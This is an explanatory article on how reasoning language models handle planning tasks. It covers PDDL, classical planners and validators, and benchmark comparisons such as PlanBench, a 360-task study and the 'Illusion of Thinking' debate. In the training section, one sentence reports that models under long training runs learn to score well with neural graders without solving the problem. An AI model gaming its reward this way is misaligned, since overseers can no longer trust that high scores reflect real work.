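# Reasoning models as planning aids: how large language models explore solution spaces and check dependency constraints

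## What does planning require, and what is a reasoning model?

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a set of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers have written planning programs for more than fifty years (Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built an influential early one, STRIPS, in 1971), and the field has its own formal language and competitions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, but people now also ask them for itineraries, project schedules and delivery routes. A reasoning model is a large language model trained to produce a long stretch of intermediate reasoning before its answer, largely through reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for success). Most of the terms needed to judge how well such a model plans are older than language models.

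### A delivery from Paris to London

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, illustrate planning with a truck, a package and two cities. Suppose the truck and the package are both in Paris and the package has to reach London. The facts that hold at a given moment make up the *state*. The *goal* is a condition on the state: the package is in London, and it doesn't matter where the truck ends up. An *action* changes the state. It has *preconditions*, facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. Three actions solve the problem:

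| Moment | Truck | Package |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Paris | Paris |
| After loading | Paris | in the truck |
| After driving | London | in the truck |
| After unloading | London | London |

Planning programs need this in a form they can process, and the standard one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the first International Planning Competition. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the possible relations between them and the available actions, while the task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), a test of reasoning about actions, includes a delivery domain. Its loading action, with the names changed to suit the Paris example, looks like this:

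```
(:action load
  :parameters (?package - parcel ?lorry - vehicle ?city - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?package ?city) (at ?lorry ?city))
  :effect (and (in ?package ?lorry) (not (at ?package ?city))))
```

The words with question marks are placeholders for actual objects. The truck (here "lorry") and the package must be in the same city. After the action, the package counts as being in the truck and no longer in the city. The truck's position stays the same because the effect doesn't mention it.

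A *dependency* holds between two steps when one cannot start until the other has finished or supplied something. Unloading in London depends on both earlier steps, since the package must be in the truck and the truck must be in London. The connection between loading and driving is less obvious. The truck can leave Paris empty at any time, but the package then cannot be loaded until the truck comes back. A correct order therefore has to account for both the conditions each step needs and the conditions it removes. The full domain in *ActionReasoningBench* has a longer chain of dependencies because it adds a driver, who must board before the truck can move and may have to walk to it first.

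A *constraint* is any condition a plan must meet, such as a dependency, a deadline, a budget or a limit on a shared resource. In the Transport domain, which *Planning as Tabled Logic Programming* (2015) prints in full, each vehicle has a capacity. Picking up a package takes one place, and dropping it frees one.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning task as ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩: the states, the actions, a function γ that gives the next state, the initial state and the set of goal states. γ is undefined when an action's preconditions fail. A plan a₁, …, a_T is *executable* if every step has a next state, s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t), and *valid* if the final state s_T is also in G. Driving the empty truck to London is executable but not valid. "Feasible" means the same as "valid" when the formal description contains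 every constraint, but it is the more useful word when some constraints, such as a client's budget, appear only in a plain-language request.

### Any plan, the best plan, or no plan

The least a planner can be required to do is find any feasible plan, which researchers call satisficing planning. Finding an *optimal* plan, one that no other feasible plan beats on a specified measure, is harder. In the Transport domain, the measure is total cost: each drive adds the length of the road, and each pick-up or drop adds 1. Suppose the direct road from Paris to London has length 9, and the two roads through Calais have lengths 4 and 3. The three-step plan using the direct road costs 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, while the four-step plan through Calais costs 1 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 9, so the plan with fewer steps has the higher total cost.

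Sometimes the right answer is that no plan exists. If we remove every road out of Paris, the truck can't move, so only two states are reachable: the package is either on the ground in Paris or in the truck in Paris. Listing both states proves that the task is *unsolvable*, because neither satisfies the goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that for larger tasks, programs can prove unsolvability and issue a certificate for another program to check.

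These demands need very different evidence. A single feasible plan proves that a plan exists, and anyone can check it by walking through the steps. Proving that a plan is optimal, or that a task has no plan, requires ruling out every alternative, and there are usually far too many to list.

The reason is that the number of possible plans multiplies with each step. Suppose a delivery firm has enough trucks and packages to allow ten different actions at each step of a 20-step job. There are 10 candidates for the first step, 10 × 10 for the first two, and 10²⁰ for all twenty. A computer that checked a billion candidates a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. Each additional step multiplies the work by ten, so the work grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

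Many of those sequences return to an earlier state (load, unload, load again), and a program that records the states it has visited can skip them. This saves a lot of work, but the number of states also grows quickly with the size of the problem. The Paris–London example has six states, because the truck can be in two places and the package in three. With 20 cities, five trucks and ten packages, there are 20⁵ × 25¹⁰, or roughly 3 × 10²⁰. The *solution space* is the set of all candidate plans and partial plans, and any practical method has to leave most of it unexamined.

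### Planners, solvers and validators

A *classical planner* is a conventional program that reads the PDDL files and searches for a plan. A typical one starts from the initial state, works out which actions are possible, generates the states they lead to, and repeats the process from those states. It keeps track of the states it has visited and those it has yet to explore, and it chooses the next one using a heuristic, which is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates that cost, and with an admissible heuristic the standard search algorithm A* will return an optimal plan. *LeanPlan* (2026) has AI coding agents write heuristics along with machine-checked proofs that they are admissible.

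A *solver* instead takes a set of unknowns and formal constraints on them, often with a quantity to minimise. *Planning Anything with Rigor* (2024) expresses a delivery problem this way. Each possible action at each time step becomes a yes-or-no unknown. One constraint requires that if a truck loads a package at time t, both are at the same location at time t, and at time t + 1 the package is in the truck and no longer at the location. Another allows only one action per time step. The solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints, and the actions marked "yes" form the plan. Whoever sets up the problem has to choose how many time steps to include, so a proof that no plan fits in two steps doesn't rule out a three-step plan.

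The *validator* performs by far the easiest task. Starting from the initial state, it checks each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then checks the goal at the end. It does no searching, so a plan twice as long takes only about twice as many checks. The usual tool is VAL, and *LeanPlan* also mentions a validator that Abdulaziz and Lammich proved correct with a proof assistant. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) explains that VAL is used instead of comparing a model's plan with a stored correct answer because a task may have several correct plans, and the comparison would mark all but one of them wrong.

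Two guarantees matter when comparing planning methods. A method is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Language models guarantee neither, as Corrêa and colleagues point out. Putting a validator behind a model and throwing away the plans that fail makes the combination sound. It does nothing for completeness, because a validator cannot supply a plan that the model never wrote. Completeness is also a promise about unlimited time and memory, and a planner that would eventually find a plan may well hit its time limit first. (The word has a second use that can confuse: *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) calls a single plan "sound" if it is merely executable, whether or not it reaches the goal.)

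### How developers train and run a reasoning model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through a series of layers as lists of numbers and computes a probability for every possible next token. A model that answers immediately therefore does relatively little computation on a hard question. Users of earlier models partly addressed this with *chain-of-thought prompting*, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps that it can build on. The prompt can be as simple as adding "Let's think step by step" to the question.

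Reasoning models learn this habit in training. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that reinforcement learning improved the model's chain of thought, but OpenAI did not publish the method in detail. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the training procedure step by step.

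They began with an ordinary language model and a stock of questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result and programming problems with test cases. For each question the model wrote 16 separate attempts, with its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. Simple rules then gave a reward for a correct answer and another for keeping to the format. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. The training compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

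A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all follow the format, each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, while limiting how far the model can shift in one update. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the group, so the questions have to be hard enough that some attempts fail but easy enough that some succeed.

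Over thousands of such updates, the responses grew longer, and checking, second thoughts and alternative approaches became common, although no one had supplied examples. The responses of this experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released DeepSeek-R1, the company added training on readable examples and rewards for helpfulness. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reinforcement learning also teaches OpenAI's models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

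The method depends on a reward that is hard to game. Guo and colleagues didn't use neural networks to grade reasoning tasks because, in long training runs, models find ways to score well with such graders without solving the problem. PDDL tasks suit this kind of training well because a validator can grade them reliably. A request to plan a pleasant week in Lisbon has no comparable grader, and there is no strong reason to assume that skill at PDDL tasks carries over to such requests.

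With *written reasoning* (the intermediate text, or chain of thought), the computation spent on a question can also vary, because a longer text takes more computation. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1 performed better when it spent more time on a question. Users can now adjust the amount of computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max", and a ceiling of 128,000 output tokens. A model's name alone therefore doesn't fully describe what someone tested.

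A reasoning model lacks a classical planner's built-in stack (a list of open choices to go back to), list of visited states and validator. According to *o1 a technical primer*, o1 uses no explicit search algorithm, and its training improves an implicit search in the chain of thought. The model backtracks in this search by writing more text. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning models, lists "Wait", "Hold on" and "Alternatively" among the phrases that mark a check or a change of course. After such a phrase, the model has to recover the earlier state from what it has already written, and nothing guarantees that the recovered state is right or prevents the model from repeating part of the search. A model with a programming tool can get around this by writing and running a program that does the search for it.

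Some of a model's work may also not appear in its written reasoning. A model produces each token by passing numbers through its layers, and designers can increase this hidden computation. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, explains "looped" designs that send the numbers through the same layers more than once. The small model Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, runs its 22 layers twice for each token. News reports in September 2026 attributed a similar design to GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. The written reasoning is therefore evidence of how a model searched, but it may be incomplete. For the o1 series, OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning.

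### Two ways to test a plan

Most of the precise evidence on planning comes from formal tasks. Corrêa and colleagues give a model the PDDL files and use VAL to check the plan it writes. They generate new tasks to reduce the chance that the model has seen them in training. They also use *obfuscated tasks*, which replace meaningful names such as "drive" and "truck" with random strings but keep the structure the same, so common knowledge about trucks no longer helps. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues instead describe each task in ordinary English and give the PDDL only to the checking program. In one version, the model writes a complete plan or declares the task unsolvable. In the other, it acts one step at a time and may inspect the state as it goes, and the attempt ends at the first impossible action.

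Other tests use realistic requests, such as booking a trip, fixing software or running errands in a simulated household. Scripts or written rules can check some of the result, such as whether an itinerary stays within budget, and human judges or another language model assess the rest. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues object that a script that checks only the final state will pass a run that broke a rule along the way. They also argue that a failure may come from a misread screen or a missing fact as easily as from bad planning, and that language-model judges tend to be lenient and sensitive to framing.

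Those objections are fair, but formal tasks gain their precision by leaving out some of the difficulties of real planning. In classical tasks, the description includes every relevant fact, every action works as described, and only the plan changes anything. Someone organising a real delivery, for example, first has to find out that the Calais road is closed on Sundays.

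## Can reasoning models produce valid plans without outside tools?

Until late 2024, the evidence suggested that language models could not produce valid plans without outside tools. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) objected that most claims about planning by these models rested on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell planning from recall. Their benchmark, *PlanBench*, uses formally defined tasks. A program generates each task and puts it into English, the model writes a plan, and a validator checks it. PlanBench covers eight abilities, including finding an optimal plan and replanning after an unexpected change, but its best-known results are for producing any valid plan in Blocksworld. In this puzzle, a hand rearranges blocks on a table into specified stacks, moving one block at a time. It can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, so it must move everything above a block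 before it can move that block.

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested the GPT models of the time on tasks like these. The best of them, GPT-4, averaged about 12% valid plans across the domains. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld tasks (34.3%), although none had more than five blocks. An example that tracked the state after every action barely helped (35.6%). GPT-4's score dropped to 4.3% when the researchers replaced the names of actions and facts with misleading words, a version they called Mystery Blocksworld, and to 2% when they used random strings. The renaming left the underlying puzzles unchanged and would not have affected a classical planner. The researchers took this as a sign that the models relied on familiar patterns and could not plan on their own. Kambhampati and colleagues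 stated in the title of a 2024 position paper that "LLMs can't plan".

OpenAI released o1-preview that September. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested it on the same 600 Blocksworld tasks for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), where "LRM" stands for large reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of them, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary model they had tried, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B. On Mystery Blocksworld, where no earlier model had reached 5%, o1-preview scored 52.8%. The Mystery wording had been public for two years and might have been in its training data, so the researchers also made a version with random strings, on which it scored 37.3%. A longer study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap in Logistics, a domain of trucks, aeroplanes and packages. The score there was 94% with the usual names and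 52% without them.

The 97.8% also came from very small puzzles, none of which needed more than 16 steps. The researchers made 110 larger ones, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, and o1-preview solved only 23.6%. The version they used seemed to have a cap on its reasoning, which may have lowered the score. A hundred tasks cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. o1-preview took about 40 seconds on a normal Blocksworld task. Fast Downward, a widely used classical planning system, solved all 600 tasks on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

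In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) compared nine models released between June 2024 and February 2025 on 93 tasks from past planning competitions. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 59 tasks (63.4%), while the classical planner Fast Downward solved 91. Both models solved every Blocksworld and elevator task, but they solved few tasks in some other domains. In Barman, where a robot bartender has to clean each glass before refilling it, o1 solved 4 of 14 tasks and Claude solved one. In Tidybot, where a household robot puts objects away, each solved one of 19. The perfect scores are hard to interpret because the tasks date from competitions held between 2000 and 2014, and the models may have seen solutions in training. Several models without extended reasoning also solved all the elevator tasks.

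### The 360-task comparison

Corrêa and colleagues addressed several of these problems in a comparison they published in 2025 and extended in 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, using the competition's size settings. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, a solved example from each of two other domains (Gripper and Logistics) and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. A task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

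Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, more than either classical planner. Scorpion Maidu solved 234, and the older LAMA, a standard baseline in planning research, solved 204. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as LAMA. Among the models without reasoning training, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

These tasks are much harder than the earlier ones. LAMA solved 57% of them, whereas Fast Downward in a LAMA configuration solved 98% of Goebel and Zips's tasks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved ten times as many tasks as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The two models differ in more than their reasoning training, so the whole gap can't be attributed to it, but nothing in the 2023 results suggested that a language model would solve so many of these tasks by writing out plans unaided.

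The totals say less than the results for each domain. Here are the scores of three of the reasoning models beside LAMA's, out of 45:

| Domain | What the plan has to do | LAMA | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearrange stacks of blocks | 28 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 18 | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| Floortile | paint a pattern on a floor with robots | 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
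| Miconic | carry passengers in an elevator | 45 | 27 | 23 | 35 |
| Rovers | collect samples and images with several rovers | 34 | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| Sokoban | push boxes to marked squares | 21 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 |
| Transport | deliver packages by road | 33 | 16 | 22 | 27 |
| Total | | 204 | 157 | 155 | 205 |

GPT-5 draws level with LAMA because of Childsnack and Spanner. On the other six domains it solved 122 tasks and LAMA solved 171.

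A model can beat a planner on Spanner tasks, where GPT-5 solved all 45 and LAMA solved only 15. In these tasks, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, picking up spanners that can each tighten only one nut. The safe rule is to pick up every spanner before moving on, and anyone who sees that can write the plan without searching, as LAMA must. LAMA probably did poorly because one of its heuristics estimates the remaining cost by ignoring every fact that an action makes false. Under that simplification, a spanner never wears out, so one appears to be enough for all the nuts. The estimate therefore doesn't favor picking up more spanners, and a worker who arrives with too few cannot go back.

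Childsnack also has a simple rule, which is to make the sandwiches for the children with allergies before the suitable ingredients run out. It is probably hard for a planner because it has many interchangeable sandwiches and trays. A search can waste a lot of time on plans that differ only in which identical tray goes to which table.

But reasoning models can fail even when a simple rule solves the task. In Miconic, the elevator can fetch the passengers one at a time and take each to the right floor. LAMA solved all 45 tasks, the largest with 470 passengers and a plan of 1,438 steps, while GPT-5 failed ten. The length of the plan is a more likely cause than the strategy, since a single wrong floor makes the whole plan invalid, but researchers dispute why reasoning models fail on larger tasks. Still, the reasoning models wrote several valid plans of more than 500 steps.

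Sokoban has no comparable shortcut. The agent can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there, and the agent has to look ahead to avoid this. In Rovers, several vehicles with different equipment have to divide up the work and transmit their results. GPT-5 trailed LAMA by the most in this domain, solving 14 tasks to LAMA's 34. The two reasoning models from other companies solved only 9 and 6.

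Two systems with the same score may also have solved different tasks. GPT-5 and LAMA each solved ten Floortile tasks, but GPT-5 solved three that LAMA did not, so together they solved thirteen.

### What happens when the names disappear

To test how much the models depended on familiar names, Corrêa and colleagues also gave them an obfuscated copy of all 360 tasks. For example, the rule that a package and a truck must be in the same city before loading becomes a rule that two objects must have the same unnamed relation to a third. LAMA's total stayed at 204 because classical planners don't use the meanings of names. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek R1 from 157 to 93. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231, which still put it ahead of LAMA and within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu.

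This is far above GPT-4's 2% on five-block puzzles with random names, and it suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning doesn't depend much on meaningful names. However, the model recognised four of the disguised domains, so it may have relied on strategies it already knew. Blocksworld, for example, has four actions whose preconditions and effects form a distinctive pattern. A model that spots this pattern can translate the random strings back into blocks and apply strategies that its training data must describe many times. Recognising Blocksworld from its rules alone takes some reasoning, but it isn't the same as planning in an unfamiliar domain. Generating new tasks doesn't rule out this explanation, because the domain's rules stay the same.

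The older Gemini 2.5 Pro's total fell only from 155 to 146 without the names, but its scores on individual domains moved in both directions. It did much worse on Miconic (23 to 9) and Childsnack (38 to 25). It did better on four domains, including Blocksworld (21 to 28) and Spanner (30 to 39), although losing information shouldn't make a puzzle easier. Part of this may be chance, as the model had only one attempt at each task. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks it solved, so the missing names may have led it to work more carefully. If so, the extra effort made up for some of the lost information, and the drop in the total understates how much the names matter.

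In a small experiment in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed increasing shares of the symbols in Blocksworld. Valid plans fell from 67.5% with no symbols renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed. The model always attempted a plan, and the extra failures came from malformed or impossible actions. However, its output was limited to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for the long reasoning that seems to make up for the loss of the original names.

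Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). They rewrote it as a puzzle about detaching and reattaching the nodes of a graph, with no mention of blocks, stacks or a table. Gemini 3 Pro could still solve large instances. In tasks that asked for one tall tower built from blocks scattered across many others, its failures on the graph version began at around 90 target blocks and became consistent after 150, earlier than on the ordinary version. When all the dimensions of the puzzle grew together, it solved some graph instances larger than any it had solved as Blocksworld, but it also made mistakes on smaller ones. The model doesn't need the familiar description to solve the puzzle, but it is less reliable without it.

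### Is it a fair race?

A reasoning model uses far more computing power than a classical planner. Corrêa and colleagues ran the planner LAMA on a single processor core, and they estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, over a hundred times what they allowed LAMA. Their 2025 experiments cost only about $100 for GPT-5 and $9 for DeepSeek R1. If those figures cover both sets of 360 tasks, GPT-5 cost roughly 14 cents a task. A planner still costs far less to run, so someone who already has a PDDL description has little reason not to try one first.

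With more than 30 minutes and more memory, the planners LAMA and Scorpion Maidu would surely solve more tasks. It is hard to guess how many more, but doubling the time often adds only a few because the search grows exponentially. GPT-5 always answered within the same 30 minutes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro within ten, so the comparison is reasonable for a user who will wait half an hour either way. It is less convincing as a comparison of methods, since the models had so much more hardware.

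The result also depends on the choice of planner. LAMA solved 11 fewer tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 30 fewer than Scorpion Maidu, another planner. A margin of 11 tasks in 360 is small when one domain can change the score by 30, so a different selection of eight domains could easily change the order. Dozens of domains are available, but Corrêa and colleagues judged a full test too expensive. It is safer to conclude that the best reasoning models are now in the same range as good general-purpose planners than that they have overtaken them.

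The totals also don't distinguish between two kinds of failure. LAMA fails by running out of time or memory and returning nothing, whereas a model that fails usually returns a plan that looks like a valid one. A user who relied on GPT-5 without a validator couldn't easily tell its 205 valid plans from its 155 failures. The prompt didn't ask the models to recognise impossible tasks, whereas Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did ask this in their October 2026 test of agents.

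### Shortest plans, overlapping actions and newer models

All the scores so far count any valid plan as a success, even if it includes unnecessary steps. In PlanBench's own sample answer, the yellow block starts on the orange one, the red block starts on the blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, unnecessarily moved red to the table, and then put orange on red. Its six-step plan passed, although four steps would have been enough.

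Bohnet and colleagues tested for the shortest plan directly. They set up their Blocksworld towers so that a formula gives its length:

shortest plan = 2 × (blocks lying on top of the target blocks) + 2 × (number of target blocks − 1)

Each block in the way takes two actions to move, one to lift it and one to put it down, and each target block except the lowest takes two more to put in place. In one of the tasks, block 3 has to end up on block 16. Seven blocks are stacked above block 3 and three above block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 steps.

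The detailed results are less impressive than the abstract's claim that models track the optimum with "near-perfect precision". Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 target blocks. But in the set with one target block per tower, it wrote a valid plan for about 58% of the tasks and a shortest plan for 21%, so only about a third of its valid plans were optimal. With two target blocks per tower, it still wrote valid plans for about 58% of the tasks, but shortest plans for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% too long. In that version, clearing the way to one target block affects the other, so the model can no longer treat each tower as a separate job.

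The classical planners did even worse. LAMA began to fail or produce increasingly long plans at about 25 target blocks, and an A* planner that guarantees optimal plans solved nothing, though it had only 60 seconds per task. The puzzles are also unusually easy for anyone who notices their structure. A short program written for this puzzle could solve every one-target-per-tower task optimally, because it would only have to clear each tower and stack the targets in order. Gemini 3 Pro's achievement was finding that method itself from a PDDL description and one example, which a general planner doesn't do.

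Optimal planning is much harder when the problem's structure is less convenient. In *LexiCon*, Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked models for the shortest plan that also obeys extra conditions, such as keeping a certain door locked throughout, and used a classical planner to find the correct length. OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of the Blocksworld tasks with one extra condition and for none of those with ten.

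Classical tasks also leave out time. In a real project, actions have durations and can overlap, and the goal is often the shortest makespan, the time from the start of the first action to the end of the last. If two people can work at once, the plan with the fewest actions may not finish first. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such problems, with 600 generated dependency graphs of 5 to 100 actions. The benchmark also includes robot tasks in which machines share stations, work to deadlines or keep track of stock. In one setting, the model writes the schedule without a solver, which makes it a natural next step from the 360-task comparison.

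OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested very differently in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), as a robot controller on 12 benchmarks. Before each task, the model studied any available demonstrations and wrote itself notes and helper programs. During the task, it saw the results of its actions and could correct them. When the researchers allowed ten times the usual number of steps on RoboDojo, a set of manipulation tasks, its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%. It could often tell that an attempt had failed and try something else. It had more trouble tracking its progress across many subtasks and could not reliably recover from mistakes that were hard to undo. A model that writes a complete plan in one attempt does not see the results of its actions, so a high score on RoboDojo is a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra would do on the 360 PDDL tasks.

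## Why does performance fall as problems get larger?

A model may solve small puzzles but fail on large ones for at least four reasons. It may make an occasional slip, such as letting a passenger out on the wrong floor, and a longer plan has more steps at which to slip. It may lose track of the current state and plan from an outdated one. It may reach its output limit, or stop writing before then. The larger puzzle may also need a harder search, with more dead ends to avoid. Accuracy falls with size in all these cases, so a plot of accuracy against size is not enough to identify the cause. The cause matters in practice because raising the output limit, for example, does not help a model that has lost track of the state.

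### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and one error ruins the plan. The probability that all T steps are right is

P = p^T

If p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000, P is about 37%. If p = 0.999, P drops to about 0.005%, or one success in 22,000 attempts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate s:

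T = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a plan of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, and with 99.99%, about 6,931. Going from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a short test, but it lets the model complete plans ten times as long at the same success rate.

Correcting errors along the way greatly improves a model's chance of completing a long problem. Suppose a model makes an error at one step in 10,000, which gives it a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly. If it corrects nine out of ten errors before it gives its final answer, an error remains at only one step in 100,000, and that chance rises to about 90%. Reasoning models have some opportunity to do this because they can abandon a draft in their written reasoning, but they can't take back an impossible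 move once it is in the final plan.

The formula also assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words came in, a task that needs no planning. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, ordinary models made more mistakes of their own, and larger models did this too. Reasoning models were not affected in the same way. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one response, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

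Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the simple formula fits real results poorly, and proposed another. In their account, small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that determines which earlier tokens matter for the next one. The output goes wrong only when the accumulated error passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable parameters. If one of them (the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go) equals 2, it simplifies to

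accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A model can therefore look almost perfect up to a certain size and then fail quickly, although nothing about its method has changed. The full formula matched the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on most of eight repetitive tasks, but it failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since the parameters are fitted separately to each curve, a good match supports the proposed mechanism without proving it.

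### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known evidence of a sudden failure comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper that appeared in June of that year, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of n disks has to move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
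- **Checker Jumping.** A row of n red and n blue checkers has to swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** A group of n actors and their n agents has to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** This is the familiar task of rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. They made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero, which the paper calls a collapse. In Tower of Hanoi, performance began to fall at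 seven or eight disks.

Two further results made the paper controversial. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. OpenAI's o3-mini showed this most strongly. The models also still failed at about the same size when the prompt included a solution algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

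### The replies

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. One objection was that answers to the largest Hanoi puzzles could not fit within the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. The limit doesn't explain failures at eight disks, which need only 255 moves. Lawsen's explanation was that models choose to stop early, and the comment quotes one that did so "to avoid making this too long".

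A simpler and more damaging objection was that Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution and counted every attempt at them as a failure. With a boat for three, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small. This is good evidence that the models knew the method but weaker evidence that they could plan, since the program is a textbook example and writing it doesn't require keeping track of the disks.

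Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving back and forth without making progress. In River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable ones.

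In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They answered that their models had already failed River Crossing at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and that the first mistake came as early as move 4. In the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50, long before the model could have reached its output limit. They also ran DeepSeek R1 with random token sampling turned off, and it still failed at eight disks.

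### Which claims survive?

The Hanoi collapse was real for the models of 2025, and output limits don't explain it, given the early mistakes and the test with short requests. The River Crossing results are now much less convincing. The answer about three pairs holds for the models that Apple tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, so the failure may not have been general even then.

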